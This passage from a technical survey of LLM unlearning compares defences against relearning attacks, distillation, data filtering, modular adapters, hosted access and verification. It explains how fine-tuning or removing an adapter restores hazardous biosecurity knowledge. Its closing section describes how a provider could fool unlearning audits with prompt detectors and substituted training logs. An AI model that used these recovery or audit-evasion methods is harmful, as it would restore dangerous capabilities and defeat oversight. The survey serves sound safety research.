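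A later comparison found no such benefit on TOFU. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, fine-tuned unlearned copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 20 forgotten question-answer pairs and tested them on the remaining pairs. They scored each answer's overlap with the correct one from 0 to 1. After this attack, seven hardened versions of NPO, including one with sharpness-aware training, averaged 0.41, compared with 0.35 for ordinary NPO.

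That average is not a fair test of some of the defences. On a combined measure of remaining knowledge, ordinary NPO scored 0.30 before the attack and the sharpness-aware version scored 0.76. The sharpness-aware version had kept twice as much general usefulness, but apparently mainly because it had forgotten so little. Its result is therefore almost no evidence about whether flattening protects a model that has forgotten. Four other hardened versions had forgotten about as much as ordinary NPO and also averaged 0.35 after the attack, which is much better evidence against a benefit from hardening.

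### How far should forgetting go?

BLADE, a method from Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, stops pushing on a word as soon as the model is unsure enough about it. At each position in a forgotten text, it measures the entropy $H(p)$ of the model's predictions, which is highest when every word in the vocabulary is equally likely. With a vocabulary of $V$ words, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \tau\log V-H(p)\big),$$

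where $\tau$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches $\tau\log V$, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. Before each forgetting step, BLADE also trains briefly on the retain set to repair any damage from the previous step.

BLADE trains only low-rank adapters, and this seems to help. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained all the weights on the Harry Potter books instead, the retain score fell from 0.658 to 0.306. After forgetting 20 of TOFU's authors, the adapted Llama-3.2-1B had a model utility of 0.593, nearly the same as the retrained reference's 0.591. It was also robust to rephrased questions and adversarial prompts.

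Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that BLADE's performance degrades under relearning, when someone fine-tunes the model on the forget set. They suspect that BLADE's training moves the weights only just far enough to hide the forgotten text.

Yin and colleagues try to create such a margin. For each word of a forgotten answer, they define

$$m_\theta=\log p_\theta(\text{right word})-\log p_\theta(\text{strongest rival}).$$

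The margin is the log of the ratio of the right word's probability to its strongest rival's. If those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.40, the margin is $\log(0.05/0.40)\approx-2.1$. It was measured at the most uncertain position in each answer, for fourteen unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the unlearned model's average margin was still above the retrained reference's. The exception was a model that unlearning had broken.

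Part of the paper's explanation is that NPO's gradient shrinks once a word is unlikely, while the retain term continues to oppose unlearning. Smoothing the same loss doesn't change this, which may be why the four hardened versions did no better.

Their remedy, Margin Calibration, adds a term that keeps pushing for as long as the margin is above the reference's margin $m_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\Big(1+e^{\kappa(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})}\Big).$$

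Yin and colleagues set $\kappa=5$, so the push is almost at full strength when the margin is one unit too high, at half strength when the two are equal, and close to zero when the margin is one unit too low. Another term limits changes to the model's answers on ordinary instructions. They train a rank-32 adapter with these terms and the original unlearning loss for 80 steps, on top of an already unlearned model.

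Margin Calibration lowered the fourteen methods' average score after the 20-example attack from 0.41 to 0.18. It also improved resistance to full fine-tuning for every method tested, and in smaller tests it remained effective against larger relearning adapters and trained prompts. With up to 100 relearning examples, no score rose above 0.33. When no retrained reference is available, the developer can use the model from before unlearning as the guide, which weakened the protection only slightly.

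This sharply reduced average model utility on TOFU, from 0.27 to 0.11, and with RMU utility fell to zero. General knowledge declined less. In the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.03 of its previous value for eleven of the fourteen methods.

The relearning scores are also hard to interpret without a reference. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report an answer overlap of 0.379 for a retrained Llama-3.2-1B that had never seen the same 20 authors. The two teams may score answers slightly differently, but if the numbers are comparable, the unprotected models' 0.41 is little evidence that much knowledge came back. The 0.18 after Margin Calibration would also be well below the retrained model's score, even though an attacker had just trained the calibrated model on such answers.

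The method overshoots the reference by design, as with the −1.87 in the toy matrix. On Llama-3.2-1B, the average margin ended 30.8 units below the reference's, which corresponds to odds more than ten trillion times lower. This is bad for someone who wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the data, because an outsider could recognize forgotten text by the model's unusually low confidence. On average, the usual detectors could still distinguish it about as well as before. The overshoot might be acceptable to a developer who only wants to keep hazardous knowledge from users, if it didn't damage the rest of the model so much.

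Yin and colleagues also prove a limit on what an attacker can achieve. If $\Delta$ is the unlearned model's margin minus the reference's, then after $N$ training steps

$$\Delta_{\text{after}}\le\Delta_{\text{before}}+N\eta H G+\tfrac12N\eta^2H^2L+c.$$

Here $\eta H$ is the largest allowed step, $G$ and $L$ describe how steeply the margin can change, and $c$ is a small constant. In measured attacks, the limit was ten to a hundred times looser than the actual change, so a developer can't use it to certify a model. For any fixed starting margin, taking enough steps or large enough steps makes the limit positive, and the guarantee no longer holds.

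### Changing directions that relearning rarely touches

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, focus more on the direction of a change than on its size. Like Xiao and colleagues, they found that unlearning and relearning both concentrate on the directions in which a layer's activity varies most. In Llama-3.1-8B, 33–41% of the change that existing unlearning methods made within the analysed directions was in the 50 with the most variation, compared with 34% for a relearning attacker. Ordinary text uses the same directions, so changing them also damages general ability.

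RepSelect avoids them. It collects the gradient of the forgetting loss over the whole forget set and uses a singular value decomposition to find the 512 strongest directions in each matrix. It then shrinks the update along each direction in proportion to that direction's strength. A direction 100 times as strong as the weakest of the 512 keeps only 1% of its update. The filtered update puts about 6% of its change into the top 50 directions. Unlike Xiao and colleagues' MCU, RepSelect filters the weight update itself.

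The method applies the filtered update once, after a single pass over the data. In early experiments, longer training made forgetting stronger before an attack but weaker after it. A developer who decides when to stop training by looking only at the unattacked model may therefore train for too long.

RepSelect uses a low-rank adapter only to make the model show the unwanted behaviour before the update is calculated. It then discards the adapter and makes the lasting change directly in the weights of the model's MLP layers. Compressing that change into a small adapter afterwards would probably lose a lot of it, because RepSelect shrinks the strongest directions, leaving the change spread over many weaker ones.

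Sondej and colleagues tested three models on five kinds of material, from biosecurity to abusive replies. They fine-tuned each unlearned model for ten passes over related examples that didn't include the test questions, and kept the attacker's best result. They also tried putting five or ten examples in the prompt. The table shows the average probability a model assigns to each word of the unwanted answer.

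| Model and material | Before an attack | After fine-tuning | After an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biosecurity | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biosecurity | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

On biosecurity, the reduction that remained after fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five older methods in all fifteen combinations of model and material. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within 1–2% of the original. Part of the advantage arises because the comparison stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. NPO and RMU removed very little biosecurity knowledge within that limit, so there was little forgetting that could remain after fine-tuning.

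The protection was modest on animal abuse. Sondej and colleagues give an example in which the probability per word ended 13% below the original model's. They point out that such reductions multiply, so a particular 50-word answer becomes about a thousand times less likely. But someone who wants a harmful reply will usually accept any of many wordings, and the chance of getting one of them could fall much less.

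### Attacks that the developer did not prepare for

These papers disagree about which defences last, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacks they used. Fan and colleagues found that smoothing helped on WMDP and MUSE, but Yin and colleagues found no benefit from several smoothed or otherwise hardened methods on TOFU. Tang and Khanna made one hardened adapter look either durable or useless by switching the learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.0003. They conclude that hardening protects only against attacks similar to the one it simulates.

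Most of the evidence for Margin Calibration comes from TOFU and MUSE, benchmarks in which experimenters first teach the model the material it will forget. Sondej and colleagues avoid both for this reason and warn, citing Deeb and Roger, that tests on such recently taught knowledge may overstate how robust the forgetting is.

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Sondej and colleagues' adaptive attacker filters its updates the way RepSelect does, so it trains in the directions where the forgetting took place. It recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning in all four tests. Yin and colleagues tried an attacker that directly raises the margin, and it reached 0.154, compared with 0.179 for ordinary relearning.

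Neither result is very reassuring. When an attack does worse than ordinary fine-tuning, its failure doesn't rule out a better attack. Filtering, for example, discards most of the attacker's strongest training signal. An unwilling holder could also vary the learning rate and optimizer, as Chen and colleagues did with unhardened models.

A similar concern arises when developers tune a defence against the same attack they use to evaluate it. Sondej and colleagues did this for RepSelect and its competitors, running up to 30 trials of each method and keeping the settings that did best after the fine-tuning attack. This is fair to the competitors, but a stricter test would leave the final attacks to a separate team that sees the finished weights and chooses its own data, optimizer and training time.

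### What hardening leaves open

With all of these defences, relearning takes more examples, steps or experimentation. Someone who has only a handful of forgotten documents may recover little when RepSelect is used, and a developer may be satisfied if recovery takes a skilled person a week instead of an hour.

But a hardened adapter is still an addition to the original weights, so it can be removed as easily as a weaker one. In the toy case, hardening lowers the first entry from 1 to −1.87, so the adapter's entry is −2.87 instead of −1. A holder who leaves the adapter off gets the 1 back, however many relearning steps the developer prepared for. If the developer has fused the adapter but also published it, subtracting it from the fused weights gives $-1.87-(-2.87)=1$.

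Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider it an advantage that disabling BLADE's adapters leaves the original model intact. Hardening can therefore matter only when the holder has the fused model but neither the original weights nor the update.

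## Can any form of delivery bind a holder who wants the knowledge back?

No form of delivery can take knowledge away from someone who already has the original weights and wants to keep using them. The choice of delivery matters only for people who never had those weights or can no longer get them. A developer can keep the knowledge from these people fairly well by releasing a model that never learned it, or by running the model without releasing the weights. Both require much more from the developer than training an adapter.

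### The retained copy

An unwilling holder can ignore any later update, even a perfect one, if three premises are true: the holder has a working copy of the original weights, the holder can run it without the developer's help, and an update changes only the copies to which somebody applies it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a warning from the International AI Safety Report that once the public can download a model, nobody can roll back every copy. Laws and contracts may lead a company to install the update and delete the old file, but they do much less to constrain a person who keeps a copy in secret.

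Even if holders switch to a newer, more capable model that lacks the knowledge, as the developer might hope, they can keep the old one. They can ask the old model for a fact the new one lacks and paste the answer into the new model's prompt. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* show that a model can make good use of information in its prompt that it never learned in training.

This trick works better for facts that fit in a prompt than for skills that take a lot of training, and the old model won't improve. Removing hazardous knowledge from each new release can therefore still limit what holders gain from later models, even though it doesn't remove anything they already have.

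### Releasing only a fused model

If the developer has kept the original weights private and now publishes only a fused model, the holder has no adapter to leave off or subtract. Publishing this way takes almost no extra effort. The holder may still be able to reconstruct the original weights from several fused releases, and can also try relearning, which hardening makes more difficult but doesn't rule out.

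A better forgetting objective probably wouldn't close this gap. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025; not the Lee behind MUSE) tested what happens when a model's behaviour after unlearning is practically perfect. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the forget set, so they trained the reference model from scratch on English alone.

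They then fine-tuned the original model to copy the reference's output probabilities in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the copy relearned it much faster than the reference. A second copy, trained from random weights, relearned about as slowly as the reference. A similar experiment with multiplication and division as the forget set had the same outcome.

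All three models behaved almost identically before the attack, so the difference must come from what the first copy's weights still contained. Developers train forgetting adapters from the same kind of starting point, with less freedom to change the weights. Even if a fused model matched the retrained reference on every test question, that would therefore be poor evidence that it is safe to release.

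### Distilling the unlearned model into new weights

The second copy suggests a remedy, which is to move the unlearned model's behaviour into fresh weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. For each position in a text $x$, the student minimizes

$$\sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{student}}(y\mid x)},$$

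which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree.

Lee and colleagues train a randomly initialized student model to copy the next-word predictions of an unlearned teacher model. The training text includes Korean, but the teacher no longer makes useful predictions in Korean. Knowledge that remains in the teacher but doesn't show in its predictions has no obvious way to reach the student.

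They tried this with three unlearning methods, and in each case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher. Some students came close to a model trained without the forget set. RMU did worst in the arithmetic test, probably because its teacher was poor. The RMU teacher answered only 62% of addition and subtraction questions correctly and still got 6.8% of the forgotten ones right. The best teacher, which scored 80% and 1.3%, came from MaxEnt, a method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set.

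Full distillation takes as many training steps as the original pretraining did. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned weights instead of replacing them and then repairs the model by distillation. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the scaling constant of a low-rank adapter.) With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.02 and a noise value of 0.03 give $0.4\times0.02+0.06\times0.03=0.0098$. Setting both numbers to 1 gives a completely new model.

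More damage made the forgetting last longer, but the repair took more compute. In the language test, even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute. The attacks ran for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic, and the researchers kept the best result from ten learning rates.

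The 60–80% is a ratio of training steps, so it probably understates how much computation UNDO needs. Every distillation step also runs the teacher model, which takes about a third as much computation as a full training step. Adding that third raises the range to roughly 80–107%. The clearer saving is in labelling, because the developer has to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

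The evidence from larger models is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made RMU and MaxEnt more resistant to relearning WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity material, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off on that model. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of its original pretraining data.

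A developer can't send this kind of change as a small adapter, because the noise and the repair affect practically every weight. The developer also can't reuse it for the model's descendants, so the owner of each descendant would have to unlearn, damage and distil their own model, and would need enough general text to do it.

### Leaving the data out of pretraining

The developer can also train a model that never sees the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biosecurity with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They had another language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biosecurity forget set. Their strongest filter then dropped every pretraining document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the total. A weaker version used a classifier to restore some of the harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the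 models did about as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biosecurity text, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs and used less than 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. A holder who wants the knowledge back could train for much longer on a modest budget.

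Circuit breaking, one of the safeguards in the comparison, closely resembles a forgetting adapter. It trains low-rank adapters in six layers to push the model's internal activity on harmful text away from its original direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but didn't improve the filtered models' biosecurity scores. A holder could therefore remove the adapter's protection by accident, without training on biology papers.

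Filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it reads in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the right paper's abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, unless the researchers fine-tuned the model first. No defence they tried withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the abstract. They point out that someone who can already find the right passage may gain little from asking a model about it.

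The durability of filtering is also in some doubt. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that short attacks on the same models could eliminate or even reverse the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found far less resistance in smaller models. They treated medicine as the unwanted subject and removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. "Token filtering" hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents.

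| Model size (parameters) | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The 100,000 tokens here and the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* aren't directly comparable, because the two experiments measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts every word of a paper, which depends heavily on vocabulary and style that a model may pick up quickly. Their unfiltered models were also small and trained on fairly little text, so they were easier to match.

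DETER combines filtering with unlearning during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. In the largest model, recovering the knowledge then took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone. The unlearning steps barely changed the model's performance on general text but made it somewhat worse at biology. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the two million tokens needed for recovery are only about as much text as a few hundred research papers.

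Filtering pretraining data can be selective outside language too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

The main drawback of filtering is that the developer has to know what to leave out before training starts. If a patient asks for deletion a year after release, the developer has to pretrain again. Anyone who has an earlier, unfiltered model can keep using it.

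### Keeping removable data in its own module

A developer who expects deletion requests for some data can store that data separately from the start. *AdapterSwap* splits a collection of documents into groups and trains one low-rank adapter on each, leaving the base model frozen. For each prompt, a small retrieval model picks the most relevant adapter that the user is allowed to access.

As in MAAT, the adapter supplies the knowledge. In the toy case, the first entry of the stored matrix would be 0, and the adapter would add the 1. Without the adapter file, nobody could get the first answer from the matrix.

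To delete one document, the developer retrains only the adapter for its group. In the tests, this involved training less than 0.1% of the number of parameters in the base model and was up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole collection again. Fleshman and Van Durme used perplexity to measure how well the model could complete the deleted documents. Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every word with certainty and rises as it becomes less sure. Deletion raised it from 1.8 to 11.9 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.4 to 15.4 on Mistral-7B.

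As with MAAT, the base model may retain some of the deleted material, since the test documents came from public websites. The retrieval model also chose the right adapter for only 69–81% of the prompts.

Grimes, Kuo and colleagues, in *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, make the modules much smaller. They confine what the model learns from each document to a separate small set of parameters, so a developer can remove any combination of documents at once, without retraining. A server could leave out different documents for different users. Grimes, Kuo and colleagues report strong unlearning on TOFU.

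Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, apply the idea to whole datasets in models with up to 37 billion parameters. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few of several subnetworks. If $r_i(x)$ is the router's score for expert $M_i$, each such layer computes

$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}\text{softmax}(r(x))_i\,M_i(x).$$

Each data owner trains one expert on their own data, alongside a frozen copy of a public model, and also trains that expert's row of the router. No other expert learns from that data, so deleting the owner's expert and its row deletes everything the model learned from it. The combined experts improved on the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tasks, so the model still benefits from data that is kept separate in this way.

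Owners can choose to tune the router further on public text, using a classifier trained on their private data to select text that resembles it. The tuned router could then retain a faint trace of a deleted dataset, though hardly enough to recover any text. A bigger limitation is that each expert covers a whole dataset, so removing a single document means retraining the expert.

The retained-copy argument applies to all of these designs, because a holder who saved the old adapter or expert can put it back. They work well if the developer never gave the holder the module. For example, a developer could release the base model to everybody and send the virology module only to approved laboratories, but if one of those laboratories leaks the file, the developer can't take it back.

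El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, object that withholding modules defeats much of the purpose of an open release, and that distributing large files securely becomes impractical as models grow. They propose releasing all the weights but hiding some abilities behind a secret key. The key lists pairs of attention heads and neurons in different layers that must swap places, which involves about 5% of the parameters. Without the swaps, the model works normally but lacks the hidden abilities.

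El Feghali and colleagues first train the model to work in both arrangements, then teach the private material only to the rearranged version. In a test with 400 invented biographies, a 180-million-parameter model recalled every fact with the key and none without it. The extra training can be as little as 5% of ordinary pretraining. They report that the method resists attempts to extract the knowledge by fine-tuning, but their largest model has only 650 million parameters.

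Unlike withholding a module, this mechanism gives every holder the knowledge, so the protection can be trusted only against attacks it has already survived. The key is also much easier to leak than an adapter because it is so small. A developer can't add the mechanism to an existing model, since rearranging weights that weren't trained for it ruins the model.

### Access through a hosted service

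With a hosted service, the provider keeps the weights and users only send prompts. The provider is then the only holder, so it doesn't matter that a forgetting adapter is easy to remove. Companies already offer many of their most capable models this way, so it almost certainly works at scale.

A separate rank-8 adapter on a matrix of width 4,096 adds only about 0.4% more multiplications, and a fused adapter adds none. The provider can also watch for suspicious prompts and, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, let trusted users consult a database of sensitive material with a model that lacks that knowledge.

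Users give up control when the provider hosts the model. A hospital that can't send patient data to another company can't use the service, and researchers can't study the weights. Customers who are allowed to fine-tune the model through the service can also try to relearn the forgotten knowledge, so the provider has to test their fine-tuned models or restrict their training data.

Users of a hosted model cannot verify that the provider turns the adapter on for every request or protects the original weights from theft, so they have to trust it to do both. Anyone who steals the original weights can keep using them regardless of later updates.

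### Weights sealed in attested hardware

Attested hardware is meant to let people run a model on their own machine without being able to read or change the model. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them. When the machine starts, a protected processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key built into the chip. The developer checks the signature and sends the decryption key only if the software is an approved version. The processor then decrypts the weights inside memory that the machine's owner can't read.

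For a forgetting adapter, the approved software would have to apply the adapter every time the model runs and prevent users from exporting the weights or fine-tuning them freely. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip loaded this software, but the developer still has to test whether the adapter makes the model forget.

This arrangement requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, the approved software and the physical security of the device. Physical security is the weak point here, because an unwilling holder has the machine in their own building and can take as long as they want to attack it. Researchers have extracted secret keys from protected processors, and a holder who did so once would have the original weights permanently.

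Nvidia has built this kind of protection into its data-centre GPUs since the H100. These GPUs can run large language models, and cloud companies rent them out. Much of the slowdown comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, so the slowdown should matter less for a big model that stays in the GPU's memory and does a lot of computation for each prompt. Nobody seems to have published a test of a forgetting adapter on such hardware.

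### Proof that the adapter was on

Cryptography can remove some of the need for this trust. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the values of $W_0$, $B$ and $A$ without revealing them. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the answer came from the committed weights with the adapter applied. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Such proofs rely on random spot checks, and the toy model can illustrate the principle. Suppose a provider claims to use $F=W_0+BA$. A checker picks a random column, say $v=(3,1,2)^\top$, and compares two calculations:

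$$Fv=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_0v+B(Av)=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-3\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two results agree. If the provider had secretly used the original matrix, the first calculation would give $(3,1,2)^\top$, which would not match the second. When the checker draws each entry of $v$ at random from a very large set, a wrong matrix has almost no chance of passing. A real proof does something similar for every layer while keeping the matrices hidden.

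The method needs no trusted chip, but somebody has to confirm that the committed adapter is the right one and that it works. The bigger obstacle is computing time. Researchers have produced proofs for language models with billions of parameters, but proving a single pass through such a model can take minutes, while running it takes well under a second. A provider of a large model could hardly do this for every answer. It could instead commit to all its answers and prove a few that an inspector picks at random.

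A proof of this kind protects the public from a dishonest provider, but it does not restrain an unwilling holder, who can run the original weights in private without offering a proof. Even a holder who gives a valid proof for one answer can run a second copy of the model without the adapter.

### Passing the test without forgetting

A provider that wants to keep using the deleted data can also cheat when its unlearning is verified. The easiest check to fool is a list of questions about that data. The provider can add a detector like the one in O3 and turn on the adapter only for prompts that resemble the inspector's. The model then passes the inspection but still uses the data when it responds to other prompts.

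An inspector might instead ask for the training log and repeat the training to see whether it produces the same weights. This isn't conclusive either, because different data can produce the same update. Suppose a model has a single weight, and one training step used a deleted record with a gradient of 2. Two other records have gradients of 1 and 3, which average 2. If the provider logs those two instead, the step produces exactly the same weight, and the original model looks like one that never saw the record. In a real model the match would be only approximate, but the inspector has to accept small differences because repeated training runs on GPUs rarely agree exactly.

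Matching the retrained reference's answers doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, as the experiment with Korean showed. The inspector can also try relearning, but a provider who knows the relearning recipe can harden the model against it. Tang and Khanna's hardened QwQ adapter would have passed this test at the learning rate it was prepared for and failed at three times that rate.
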